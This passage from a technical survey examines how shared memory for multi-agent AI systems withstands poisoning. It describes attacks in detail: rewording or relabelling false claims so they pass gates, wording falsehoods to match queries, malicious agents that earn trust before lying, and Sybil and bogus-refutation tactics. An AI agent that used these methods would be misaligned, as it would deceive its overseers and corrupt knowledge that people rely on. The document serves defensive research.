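| Language model as judge | 0.33–1.00 | 0.32–1.00 | 0.19–0.45 | 0.40–0.78 |
| Source-type gate | 0.12–0.16 | 0.13–0.48 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Independence vote, DEPEN, or review of everything correlated | 0.12–0.33 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.11–0.18 | 0.13–0.17 |

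The majority vote promotes a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing in view contradicts it. Agents tend to cite only what supports them, so contradicting evidence rarely reaches the vote. With Llama, the vote refused 89% of false claims, but the reader still gave false answers in 45% of scenarios, compared with 47% when the system shared everything. Llama's agents repeated each falsehood many times, and one admitted copy was enough to mislead the reader. A gate can therefore have a high refusal rate per claim and still leave the memory contaminated.

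The three rules in the last row require at least two independent sources or send correlated support to review. They rejected true claims more often than false ones. In the 60 basic scenarios they admitted no true claim with any model, although in some of them a second agent had independent confirmation. This is probably because the rules evaluated each claim by the sources it cited, and no agent cited a document that only another agent had seen. A builder who wants to count independent support has to pool the evidence from all agents first.

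The source-type gate promotes a claim if a recent, authoritative source supports it and nothing contradicts it. It was the only policy that kept false answers below 10% while answering most questions. All its correct answers came from scenarios with an authoritative document, and it answered none correctly in the scenarios that required combining facts.

### What one admitted falsehood does

On the 553 questions for which the memory held a single false claim and no true one, the reader repeated the false claim 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The reader had no other source, and its instructions described the memory as "vetted beliefs", so an agent with its own tools might do better.

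A competing true claim helped a great deal. With one true and one false claim, the reader gave only the false value in 15% of 160 cases and named both values in another 29%. The share of answers mentioning the false value ranged from 16% with Claude Opus 5 to 60% with Qwen. The true claim helped less against three or more false ones, where the reader gave only the false value in 42% of cases, though there were only 24 such cases. All the evidence on competing claims comes from the conflict scenarios, such as the one about the county board.

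None of the policies tried to correct anything. Across all the runs, 1,695 false claims entered the memory and stayed there.

Li and colleagues also tested parts of two published systems. Mem0, one of the products that flattened Alice's remark in *Manufactured Confidence*, merges new claims with similar ones already stored. With Llama, it merged 86% of admitted claims, but false claims remained in 60% of scenarios, compared with 63% for the plain store. Merging reduced five copies of a false claim to one, but that one copy was still enough to mislead the reader.

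A-MemGuard checks whether a candidate claim is consistent with its cited sources and with nearby memories. It rejected 18% of false claims with Llama and at most 1% with the other models. With Claude Opus 5, it withheld about a third of the true claims and none of the false ones. The false claims passed because each matched the false document it cited.

### Rewording, labels and independent errors

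To see why the better policies failed, Li and colleagues gave one agent a false document and a copy of it. They varied the copy's wording and label. The table shows how often the reader gave the false answer.

| Policy | Exact copy | Reworded copy, labelled web text | Reworded copy, labelled register document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Majority vote | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
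| Source-type gate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Independence vote | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| DEPEN | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Comparison by meaning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| True lineage known | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The independence vote and DEPEN recognised copies by their similar wording, so a paraphrase could pass as a second source. Comparing texts by meaning, using a language model to test whether each implies the other, removed most of this problem. The source-type gate did not check for copies. It rejected web text and accepted a register document, so relabelling the falsehood from one to the other was enough to get it admitted.

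The last row of the table shows an ideal policy that no deployed system could match, because it uses the lineage that Li and colleagues wrote into the scenarios. Lineage lets the policy avoid counting copied evidence twice, but it can't separate true claims from false ones, since two independent sources can both be wrong. When two independent documents supported a claim, the policy admitted it in 95% of scenarios where it was false and 90% where it was true. It also refused every true claim whose second source was a copy.

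These comparisons used only ten scenarios of each kind per model, and only Qwen and Claude Opus 5 ran the last two policies. The scenarios are invented, so the results show how each kind of rule can fail but not how often it would fail in a company's memory.

Repetition between agents added few false claims to the shared memory in one test. When Li and colleagues stopped Claude's agents from reading the memory, the agents proposed 2.2 claims per scenario instead of 8.3, but the number of false claims written barely changed, from 28 to 27. The test used a policy of sharing everything, under which one copy of a false claim does as much harm as ten. Nobody has yet tested whether repetition does more harm under a policy that counts how many agents support a claim.

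### Deciding what to refuse and when to ask

A builder has to choose which mistakes to accept. Requiring independent sources blocks exact copies but loses any true claim that only one agent could observe. Requiring an authoritative source keeps those observations but loses most of what people mention in conversation or on a wiki. The table applies both rules to the claim that billing now uses MongoDB.

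| Support for the claim | Two independent sources required | Authoritative source required | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logged reading of the live configuration file | Refuse | Admit | Admit as observed |
| Three agents that read one wiki page | Refuse, if the system spots the link | Refuse | Count once and request a reading of the file |
| Two engineers who report it separately | Admit | Refuse | Admit as reported, and check before any risky use |
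| A logged reading that conflicts with an admitted claim | Refuse | Abstain | Reread the file, and show both claims as disputed until then |

The suggested actions are untested, but they follow from the failures above. The source-type gate did best in the benchmark but failed when the label was wrong, so the system should set the label from its own records, as it does for tiers. A register document would then count only as reported, however official it looks. A gate that requires the observed tier is harder to fool, but it would also reject claims about a team's plans or its reasons for a decision, which no tool call can observe.

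Showing disputed claims side by side helps when the memory already holds a falsehood, but when the existing claim is true, the new one only adds confusion. When shown only true claims, the reader almost never gave a false answer. Under the tier rule suggested earlier for contradictions, a lower-tier new claim should therefore stay in quarantine until someone checks it.

Requesting more evidence is worthwhile when the supporting reports share a lineage, when they conflict with an admitted claim, or when the decision depends on a label that the system can't confirm. The request should name a check that could come out differently even if the existing sources share an error. For example, it could ask an agent to reread the configuration file rather than ask a fourth agent to read the wiki page. If two configuration files might both be left over from an abandoned migration, a test connection to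 the database would be better.

The number of review requests can become a problem. At the rates in Qi and colleagues' project, a memory that receives 40 candidates a day would send about 20 to review under the simple rule and 28 under GovMem. Many of these checks need only one tool call, so the system can assign them to an agent that had no part in the original claim and keep human reviewers for claims that no tool can settle.

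Fixed rules may also leave useful information unused. CPB includes a second test with 400 cases built from public fact-checking data, in which the correct decision depends on a claim's support and the number of independent sources. The best fixed rule chose the right action in 37% of cases, while two simple statistical models trained on similar cases reached about 65%. However, the models needed all the evidence for a case at once, which a live system rarely has when the first report arrives.

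## Using the weights when memories are retrieved

An admitted claim must still rank high enough in a search to be retrieved. The simplest way to make trust affect the ranking is to add it to the similarity score. In tests of Aegis, an open-source memory layer, a small weight on trust failed to stop an attack, and a large one hid true claims.

### Similarity plus trust in Aegis

Quantify Labs' *Aegis Memory*, the project page, describes a store that several agents can share under access rules. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum:

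score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + three smaller terms

The smaller terms cover how useful a memory has proved, its age and its provenance details. The trust value is 0 for untrusted memories, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal, 0.85 for privileged and 1.0 for system. Aegis sets the trust level based on the channel, and a caller can lower its own level but not raise it. User input and system configuration count as internal or privileged. Web pages, tool output and anything another agent writes count as untrusted.

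These levels are closer to origins than to trust scores, because an agent's record of confirmed claims doesn't affect them. The deployment agent and the poisoning agent would both get level 0.

### An attack with 360 plain falsehoods

*Utility Under Attack*, by Arulnidhi Karunanidhi of Quantify Labs, measures how well this ranking withstands poisoning. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the evidence for each question in about 50 sessions of chat history. For each question, a language model invented a false answer and wrote three short exchanges that asserted it in the question's wording. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the false exchanges gave the number as 15. This added 360 false memories, or 1.2% of the corpus. The false memories were labeled untrusted, and the genuine conversations were labeled internal.

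| Condition | Accuracy | False share of retrieved memories | Questions with a false memory in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, trust term off | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights (w_s = 0.60, w_t = 0.15) | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, corrected weights (w_s = 0.45, w_t = 0.35) | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

Each search returned 15 memories, so 20% means all three false ones reached the reader every time. With the shipped weights, the system answered two more questions correctly than with no trust term, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

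Aegis also screens content before storing it, but the screening refused none of the 360 because the false memories contained no instructions for it to detect. Recognizing them as false would require the correct facts, such as how many playlists the user had. In a separate test, the full screening pipeline caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in tool output and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. (The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, which comes from a version without the language-model stage.)

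The attack was also weak. Karunanidhi generated the falsehoods in a single pass and didn't refine them against the search, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage.

### How much similarity can trust outweigh?

Suppose a true memory and a false one differ only in trust and similarity. The true one has an advantage of Δprior in trust, and the false one has an advantage of Δsim in similarity. The true memory's score minus the false one's is

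w_t × Δprior − w_s × Δsim

This is positive, and the true memory ranks higher, only while

Δsim < w_t × Δprior / w_s

Δprior between internal and untrusted memories is 0.7, so the margin is 0.15 × 0.7/0.60 = 0.175 at the shipped weights and 0.35 × 0.7/0.45 = 0.544 at the corrected weights. The false memories copied the question's wording, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. That advantage exceeds the shipped margin but not the corrected one, which explains why the shipped setting did almost nothing.

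In the billing example, the true PostgreSQL claim might have a similarity of 0.50 and the false MongoDB claim 0.82. Without the smaller terms, the shipped weights score the true claim 0.405 and the false one 0.492. The corrected weights score them 0.470 and 0.369.

The margin also depends on the labels. If the false memory were labeled unknown instead of untrusted, Δprior would shrink to 0.2 and the corrected margin to 0.156, so the attack would succeed again. A builder who replaces Aegis's trust values with belief weights has to repeat the calculation. Under the combined formula suggested earlier, a confident observation from an accurate agent gets 0.83 and an unsupported claim gets 0.50. That gap of 0.33 gives a margin of 0.257 even with the corrected weights, which is too small to offset a gain of 0.32. Rescaling the belief weights so that the neutral value becomes 0 would widen the gap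 to about 0.66.

### Why a larger trust weight hides true claims

A margin of 0.544 also applies to honest untrusted claims. If the wiki correctly reports a migration, and the report has a similarity of 0.70 to the question, any internal memory with a similarity above 0.156 will outrank it. An internal remark about the billing team's new office might be similar enough to the question to do so.

In the original experiment, only the false memories were labeled untrusted, so the label identified which memories were false. Karunanidhi built two more corpora to test what happens when it doesn't.

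| Corpus | What is untrusted | Accuracy, trust term off | Accuracy, w_t = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | The false memories, plus harmless ones making up 18.7% of the corpus | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| N | The true evidence; there is no attack | 0.858 | 0.042 |

The trust term helped on Corpus M even though about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless. None of those harmless memories contained the answer to a question, so hiding them along with the poisoned ones removed distractions. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.700 as an upper bound on the benefit.

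In corpus N, correct answers fell from 103 of 120 to 5, and the search returned none of the evidence for any question. The reader usually responded that it didn't know, which is better than repeating a falsehood, but the memory was nearly useless. Corpus N is deliberately extreme. Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of a memory's evidence arrived untrusted, about 10% of otherwise answerable questions would become unanswerable.

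Shared memory may resemble corpus N more than a personal assistant's memory does, because other agents write most of it and Aegis labels their writes untrusted. Barely relevant remarks from users could outrank the deployment agent's reading of the configuration file. The trust term also couldn't raise that reading above the poisoning agent's claims, because both are labeled untrusted.

The corrected weight, which Karunanidhi describes as a hard exclusion filter, still let some false memories through. In the original corpus, they took up 8.8% of the results, or about 1.3 places per question. To appear in the results, a claim only has to outrank the 15th-best competitor, and text written to match the question is more likely to do so than honest evidence.

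Karunanidhi concludes from these results that no value of the trust weight is usable. The experiments covered only two settings, so this conclusion rests on the formula, but it seems sound for this attack. Even a weight chosen to give a margin of exactly 0.32 would rank an honest untrusted claim with a similarity of 0.60 below every internal memory with a similarity above 0.28. A memory store about one subject could easily contain 15 such memories.

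### A hard gate

If a large trust weight acts as a filter anyway, a builder could use a filter openly. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, present one for agents on robots and other small devices. Their system, CURATOR, scores each memory as

score = (value − λ × harm) / size in bytes

Value estimates how much the memory will help with future tasks, and λ sets how heavily harm counts. Harm combines a penalty for memories that are too specific to an old task with a provenance term. The provenance term is higher the more doubtful the memory's origin, the more often it has reinforced itself across sessions, and the more closely it resembles an injected instruction. A device accepts a memory from another agent only if the memory's score exceeds a threshold, so this check happens before retrieval. A search could apply the same check to its results.

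Wu and colleagues planted four poisoned entries and asked questions the attacker had targeted. The attack succeeded on 75% of the questions without a defence and on none with the full score. Removing only the provenance term raised the success rate back to 75% but barely changed accuracy on ordinary tasks. In a test with real devices on a wireless link, attacks between agents succeeded 2% of the time with the gate and 64% without it.

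In another test, the attacker forged the origin of entries so that they looked like the device's own conclusions. With 15 such entries, the attack succeeded 30% of the time. The gate still helped somewhat, probably because it also checks for instructions and self-reinforcement.

A claim like "The billing service uses MongoDB" wouldn't get that help. Wu and colleagues explain that genuine advice from another agent passes the gate, despite its external origin, because it doesn't resemble an instruction or reinforce itself. A plain false sentence doesn't do either, so their zero can't be applied to the kind of falsehood that got through Aegis. The receiving device also relies on the sender's own figures for part of the value. Since the provenance term can't exceed 1, a large enough claimed value would outweigh it unless the receiver limits what it accepts.

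A threshold on a combined score can also let the source label alone decide whether a document passes. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) weights provenance at 0.45, consistency with the other retrieved documents at 0.35 and relevance at 0.20, and drops anything that scores below 0.35. A document from a trusted source gets 0.45 for its label, so it always passes, however inconsistent or irrelevant it is. A document from an unknown source starts at 0.225 and passes with a relevance of 0.63, even if its consistency is zero. In the experiments, the known poison had its own label with a provenance value of 0.1, so the label identified it as poison. Karunanidhi's extra corpora were designed to remove this kind of clue.

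A language model can also decide which memories to discard. The judge in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) removes memories in which an untrusted external source makes unverifiable claims. In a company, that might remove most of the information about plans and reasons that comes from outside documents.

Gates of this kind make mistakes even when nobody is attacking. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran ordinary conversations through a gate in which a model judged each retrieved memory by itself and either trusted or dropped it. The model dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a blind audit of 50 dropped memories, only two had content that justified dropping them. Accuracy didn't measurably change, although the test could have missed a loss of two or three points. The model saw neither the question nor the conversation the memory came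 from, so a gate with access to a claim's tier and lineage might do better.

### A quota for untrusted claims

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many retrieved memories can be untrusted. A search for 15 memories with a quota of m would return up to m untrusted memories and at least 15 − m trusted ones, if there are enough. Because trusted and untrusted memories would no longer compete for the same places, a false claim worded like the question couldn't displace trusted evidence, and higher-ranked internal remarks couldn't displace a true claim from the wiki.

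Nobody has built or tested such a quota yet, but the published figures give some idea of how it would perform. The attack on Aegis put three false memories into each set of 15, so a quota of three would have let all of them through, while a quota of one would have removed two. The reader would still have seen one false claim, but probably with the true one beside it, and seeing both helped readers considerably in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark.

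Retrieving more memories doesn't easily solve this problem. On LongMemEval questions that combine information from several sessions, accuracy fell from 0.742 with 15 memories to 0.613 with 50, even without an attack, because the reader model counted plausible but irrelevant items.

A quota also does little when true and false claims come through the same channel. If the wiki's true report and three MongoDB claims are all candidates for three untrusted places, the MongoDB claims will probably take all three because they were written to match the question. Allowing only one place per lineage would help if the system recognises the copies. The quota relies on correct labels, as Karunanidhi acknowledges. A false claim labelled as internal isn't subject to it.

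### Showing conflicting claims side by side

The remaining approach is to show the reader the disagreement. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a memory that never overwrites a claim. It groups claims by subject and attribute, such as "billing service, database". If the attribute can have only one value and the active claims give two, StateFuse returns both as a conflict. A separate rule may then choose one value or abstain, but it can't alter what the memory stores.

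Volkov and colleagues compared this with a memory that returns only the latest value. They ran two tests, one with 282 benchmark questions that had conflicting evidence and one with 50 synthetic tasks in which the agent could check some facts before acting.

| Method | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Tasks completed after checks | Confident wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value only | 97.5% | 2.5% | 60% | 40% |
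| Both values, then choose one | 97.5% | 2.5% | 80% | 20% |
| Both values, abstain if the choice is close | 64.9% | 2.1% | 100% | 0% |

On the benchmark questions, abstaining lost nearly a third of the answers and prevented almost no errors, mainly because the newest value was usually right and the simpler methods rarely made mistakes. In the tasks, keeping both values let the agent wait for a check instead of acting on the wrong one. Showing a conflict is therefore worthwhile mostly where the agent can investigate it. In both tests, a plain list of all the values did as well as StateFuse's more elaborate structure.

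StateFuse's corrections would need protection in a shared memory. One kind of retraction hides every claim that states a given value, including claims that arrive later. A poisoning agent with permission to retract "billing uses PostgreSQL" could therefore hide that claim even when another agent later reads it from the configuration file.

Other systems resolve a conflict before the reader sees it. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) keeps only the memory with the higher priority, preferring team memories to individual ones, then valid memories to outdated ones, then the most recently maintained. If both billing claims are team memories and the system considers both valid, the poisoning agent can get its claim kept by writing last. *Memanto* (2026) has the agent choose whether to replace the old memory, keep it, or store both with a flag for human review. Aegis links contradictory memories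 and lets a reviewer record that one, both or neither is valid. A search that finds one linked memory can also fetch the other.

Agents often retrieve two conflicting claims without noticing the conflict. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical contradictions in collections of legal documents and asked agents to report any problems. Single agents retrieved both figures in 50.2% of cases but flagged the conflict in only 16.2%. When a lead agent had to delegate the reading, its workers together found both figures in 68.7% of cases, but the system flagged the conflict in only 13.2%. The workers often left one of the figures out of their reports, so both reached the lead in only 24.4% of cases. The memory system should therefore return conflicting claims as one entry that states the disagreement, and workers should pass on the whole entry.

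The layout of that entry also matters. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models were given one table from a government source and two identical tables from a single social media source. All the models favoured the repeated information, and a prompt about source credibility only partly corrected this. Order also had an effect in *The SMeL Test* (2025): Llama models tended to rely on the source they read first, while GPT-4o often relied on the last. Listing each value once, with the number of independent sources, is safer than printing every supporting claim.

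Printing the trust score may not help. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source and varied the source's stated reliability. When the figure rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which Gemma followed the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while GPT-5.4's hardly moved. The same score could therefore dominate one agent's decision and make no difference to another's. Since agents also tend to ignore separate source tags, the entry should state the evidence in words:

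"Sources conflict on which database billing uses. On Monday, an agent found PostgreSQL listed in the live configuration file. A wiki page lists MongoDB, but nobody has checked that entry."

### Three cases for the billing database

The table gives predicted results for each method in three situations. The predictions are based on how each method works, and they assume that the labels are correct and that the attacker copies the question's wording.

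| Method | True claim trusted, false claim untrusted | True claim untrusted, no attack | Both claims untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trust weight | The false claim ranks first | The reader sees the true claim | The false claim ranks first |
| Large trust weight | The true claim ranks first, and the false one may still appear | The true claim may disappear | The false claim ranks higher, if either appears |
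| Gate on origin | The reader sees only the true claim | The true claim disappears | Both claims disappear |
| Quota of one | The reader sees both | The reader sees the true claim, if it ranks first among the untrusted ones | The reader probably sees only the false claim |
| Side by side | The reader sees both and the evidence for each | The reader sees the true claim and its status | The reader sees both, if the search finds both |

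A quota combined with a side-by-side entry looks most promising for answering questions. The quota reserves room for trusted claims, and the links between contradictory claims bring back an opposing claim that the ranking missed. A gate is better before an agent runs a migration script, because a missing claim then causes a delay instead of damage. If both claims are untrusted, none of the methods can show which is true, and the agent has to read the configuration file.

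## How a poisoning agent games its trust score

A poisoning agent can raise its trust score by writing true claims for a while, which takes little effort, and later use that score to support a false one. How much this helps depends on the formula for belief weight. In the billing example, four confident observations from an accurate agent gave PostgreSQL odds of about 526 to 1. The table shows how many false MongoDB reports would overturn those odds under the combined formula suggested earlier, if the system treats the reports as independent.

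| Tier of the false reports | Agent with 2 confirmed claims | Agent with 50 confirmed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 8 | 4 |
| Reported | 16 | 8 |
| Unsupported | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A long record halves the number of reports the agent needs in the first two tiers, but it doesn't help with unsupported claims, because the tier limits how much the score can contribute. Capping the score itself is less effective. If the trust value t were capped at 0.8, the agent with 50 confirmed claims would need five observed reports instead of four.

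### Earning trust on easy claims

After 50 confirmed claims and no refuted ones, an agent's beta score is 51/52 = 0.981. Four refutations lower it to 51/56 = 0.911, and a fifth brings it below 0.9, to 0.895. If the system catches one false claim in ten and leaves the others unchecked, the agent will have written roughly 50 false claims by then.

Claims that nobody doubts, such as the date of an office move, are the easiest to get confirmed. Separate scores for each subject make these claims less useful to a poisoning agent, since 50 confirmed claims about offices leave its score for databases at 0.5. Separate scores for high-stakes claims work the same way. The system has to assign the subject and the stakes itself, or the agent could label trivial claims as "databases".

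Scoring each subject separately leaves honest agents with shorter records. An agent with 60 confirmed claims spread evenly over six subjects scores 0.917 in each, compared with 0.984 overall, and it has to start a new record whenever its work moves to a new subject.

### The influence limiter

An agent can also build trust by making easy claims about an important subject. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes an algorithm that deals with this by rewarding a source for being informative, not merely for being right. The algorithm is for recommender systems, which use people's ratings to predict what others will like.

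The influence limiter measures how much each rating changed the prediction. Once the true answer is known, the rater gains credit if the change reduced the error and loses credit if it increased the error. The algorithm weakens each new rating so that its potential damage never exceeds the rater's accumulated credit plus a small allowance, c/n. Here n is the number of fake identities the system should withstand, and c is the total damage it can accept. Each identity can do net damage of at most c/n, so n identities together can do at most c.

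The error could be the square of the probability that the memory gives to wrong values. Suppose an agent writes 50 true claims, each of which raises the probability of the right value from 0.99 to 0.995. Each claim reduces the error by 0.000075, so together they earn 0.00375. With an allowance of 0.01, the agent can then increase the error by up to 0.01375. If the memory gives PostgreSQL a probability of 0.95, the agent's false MongoDB report can lower it no further than about 0.87. A single true claim that raised a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would have earned 0.24, so the agent has to tell the others something they don't know before it can do much harm.

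New honest raters lose some influence too. Resnick and Sami proved that the information the limiter discards from each of them grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), and that any equally robust algorithm must discard about that much in the worst case. With c = 0.1, raising n from 10 fake identities to 1,000 doubles the logarithm. No useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake identities, because it would have to ignore honest raters completely.

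The limiter has two gaps when applied to shared memory. It counts only the immediate change in a prediction, so an agent wouldn't lose credit for false claims that others later derive from its own. It also adds up errors regardless of their consequences, so an agent could earn credit by being helpful on many small matters, then use it to make a false claim about the billing database. Weighting each error by its stakes would reduce the second problem.

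### Experiments with agents that earn trust first

Three papers from 2026 test agents that behave well before they attack. Each covers only part of the case where a language-model agent deliberately builds up its trust score in a shared memory.

*SuperLocalMemory* is the closest in setting. In its test, which seems to have used scripted operations instead of language models, an agent wrote normally 100 times and then wrote contradictory content 100 times. The agent's trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the 0.3 threshold at which the system blocks an agent from writing. If every bad write counted equally and none earned credit, the score would have fallen below 0.3 at about the 77th bad write.

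The design section of the same paper gives a different update rule from the one in the test. Trust starts at 1.0, and a contradictory write subtracts 0.02/(1 + 0.01n), where n is the number of signals the agent has already produced. The penalty shrinks as n grows, which keeps scores stable but also lets an attacker make more false writes if it behaves well first. An agent that attacked immediately would fall below 0.3 after about 42 contradictory writes. After 100 good operations, it would take about 84, assuming that trust can't rise above 1.

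In *DynaTrust*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that wrote code together, some of which turned malicious when they met a trigger. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1.0, so the malicious ones didn't have to earn trust. DynaTrust counts unsafe conduct much more heavily than safe conduct and isolates an agent whose score falls below 0.3.

| Method | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
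|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolate at the first failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

DynaTrust avoided most of the false alarms with little loss of security, but it also gave attackers time by waiting to isolate them. In an example with 20 attacks over 100 turns, the agent's trust first dropped after an attack at turn 7, but DynaTrust didn't isolate the agent until turn 69.

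*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which ten agents answer the same question. Three of the agents build a reputation, and then some or all of those three attack. In eight tests of this kind on programming problems, the best conventional method solved 78% to 82% and the MiniRep method solved 79% to 83%. The attack probably did little because at least seven honest agents answered every question. In a vote weighted by beta scores, three agents with scores of 0.981 can outvote seven others only if those seven average less than about 0.42. A shared memory often lacks this protection because only one or two agents may know a given fact, such as which database billing uses.

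MiniRep assesses each new answer as well as the agent's record. It averaged 61.95% on mathematics problems across all types of attack, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. Its lead was almost the same without an attack, so the gain seems to come from choosing better answers in general. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Park and colleagues on financial decisions, in which agents built trust with their peers and later introduced fabricated information.

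### Alternating good and bad conduct

An agent can also mix true and false claims indefinitely, particularly if the system gives less weight to old outcomes. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a long clean record gives a score of 0.917. One refutation lowers it to 0.833, but 16 confirmed claims bring it back above 0.9. If the system catches one false claim in ten, the agent can write about ten false claims for every 16 confirmed ones and keep returning to a score above 0.9.

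Random audits make a trust score harder to game, as long as they continue after an agent has earned trust. If the system froze a score after an initial test, an agent could gain permanent trust with a few good answers. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that keeps adjusting the trust between agents while they deliberate, and reports that it also works against attackers who adapt to it. If a shared memory audits a random 20% of all claims and its verifier is reliable, it catches about one false claim in five.

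The next table compares several remedies for an agent that has 50 confirmed claims and then starts lying. The middle column gives the long-run average score of an honest agent that is right 95% of the time, and the last column gives how many confirmed claims a new agent needs to reach a score of 0.9.

| Rule | False claims written before the score falls below 0.9 | Honest agent's score | Newcomer's claims |
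|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score, one false claim in ten caught | About 50 | 0.95 | 8 |
| One false claim in five caught | About 25 | 0.95 | 8 |
| One in ten caught, each refutation counts five times | About 10 | 0.79 | 8 |
| One in ten caught, starting score of 0.2 | About 20 | 0.95 | 35 |
| One in ten caught, forgetting factor of 0.9 | About 10 | 0.88 | 16 |

Heavier penalties work quickly, but the score no longer estimates accuracy. They also magnify the effect of the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier rejects 10% of true claims and passes 20% of false ones, the honest agent's score settles at 0.56. A low starting score puts the burden on newcomers, which need more than four times as many confirmed claims. More frequent audits take extra work but don't affect honest agents' scores, so they seem the best remedy to try first.

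DynaTrust also multiplies its trust updates on critical tasks. An agent then loses more trust for lying on these tasks, but gains more for good conduct. With a multiplier of five, ten confirmed claims on critical tasks would earn as much trust as 50 on ordinary ones. A builder could avoid the faster gain by applying the multiplier only to refutations.

None of these rules can reliably stop an agent that builds a good record in order to tell one important lie, since a 20% audit misses that claim four times out of five. Limiting what any score permits is more useful. For example, the system could require a fresh reading of the configuration file before any agent runs a migration script, whatever the writer's score. The drawback is that an accurate agent's urgent warning has to wait for a check, just as a newcomer's would.

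### Returning under a new identity

An agent with a ruined score may do better to start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled this problem in online communities, where players can change their names and sometimes make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from players with established reputations. They proved that no other arrangement in their model sustains much more cooperation. Entry fees let a community trust newcomers from the start but exclude those who would gain little from joining.

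A beta score that starts at 0.5 gives any agent scoring below that a reason to register under a new identity. An agent with 1 confirmed and 9 refuted claims has a score of 0.167, so registering again would triple it. The combined formula removes this incentive because it calculates trust as the number of confirmed claims divided by the number checked plus 2, which gives the old identity 1/12 and a new one zero.

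Under the same rule, an honest newcomer's reading of the configuration file doesn't affect the odds until someone confirms one of the newcomer's claims. The newcomer's trust value then rises to 1/3. The system can shorten the wait by checking newcomers' claims first.

Friedman and Resnick also discuss free pseudonyms that nobody can replace. A company issues its agents' identities, so it can do something similar by tying each one to an accountable owner and carrying the old record over when the owner registers a new agent for the same job. The drawback is that a developer who has fixed a faulty agent must still carry its old record for a while.

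DynaTrust instead replaces an isolated agent with a copy that has a clean trust score and none of the old agent's memory. In the 100-turn example, the copy's trust score was about 0.95 within three turns. Replacing the agent makes sense if an attacker corrupted its memory, but if the fault lies in the model or the developer's instructions, the copy has the same fault and the system has given the attacker a new identity.

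### Identities that vouch for each other

Sybil identities are several agent identities that one party controls and presents as independent. John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a system can't prevent them under realistic conditions without a central authority to vouch for identities. If a shared memory counts endorsements as verification outcomes, 50 endorsements from Sybils give an agent a score of 0.981 before anyone has checked any of its claims.

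Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina addressed mutual endorsement in EigenTrust, a reputation algorithm for file-sharing networks that they published in 2003. It weights each participant's ratings by that participant's own trust. The rule, repeated until the values stop changing, is

new trust of j = (1 − a) × sum over all i of (trust of i × share of i's trust given to j) + a × pⱼ

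The operator chooses a few pre-trusted peers. Their pⱼ values are equal and sum to 1, and pⱼ is zero for every other peer. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the result depends on the pre-trusted peers.

Suppose a group of Sybils gives all its trust to its own members, while everyone else gives the group a share e of theirs. If no pre-trusted peer belongs to the group, the rule settles with the group holding this share of all trust:

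(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

With e = 0.02 and a = 0.2, the group gets 7.4% of the trust, however many members it has. Without pre-trusted peers, a is zero and the group ends up with all the trust, because trust flows into the group and never leaves.

The protection depends on which peers the operator chooses to pre-trust. If the attacker controlled one of five pre-trusted peers, the group's share would rise to about 26%. Newcomers also get no trust until they receive a good rating from someone who already has some.

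A shared memory can avoid most of this by basing scores only on checks of the claims themselves, but Sybils can still pose as independent sources. MiniRep looks up each agent's underlying model in a registry and limits the total influence of agents that share one. This limit also applies to honest agents that share a model, even if each has made its own observation.

### Discrediting honest agents

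A poisoning agent can also gain influence by lowering other agents' scores. Suppose the system accepts any agent's refutation without checking it. The deployment agent, with 18 confirmed and 2 refuted claims, would fall below a blocking threshold of 0.3 after 42 bogus refutations. If each refutation counted five times, seven would be enough. Heavier penalties therefore make this attack easier unless the system controls who can impose them.

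Automatic penalties for contradiction have a similar weakness. *SuperLocalMemory* lowers an agent's trust for contradictory writes. If the poisoning agent stores the MongoDB claim first, the deployment agent could lose trust for correctly reporting PostgreSQL. The confidence rule in Trails also takes other agents' corrections into account. It limits the harm by never reducing a writer's ceiling by more than half, so bogus corrections could lower a ceiling of 0.9 only to 0.45.

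A system is safer if it treats a refutation as a claim that needs its own evidence. Neither agent's score changes until an independent verifier has checked the refutation. If the verifier rejects it, the system can count that against the agent that made it. Waiting for the check slows the removal of false claims, so the memory should mark the original claim as disputed in the meantime. The penalty may also discourage honest agents from reporting errors when they aren't sure.

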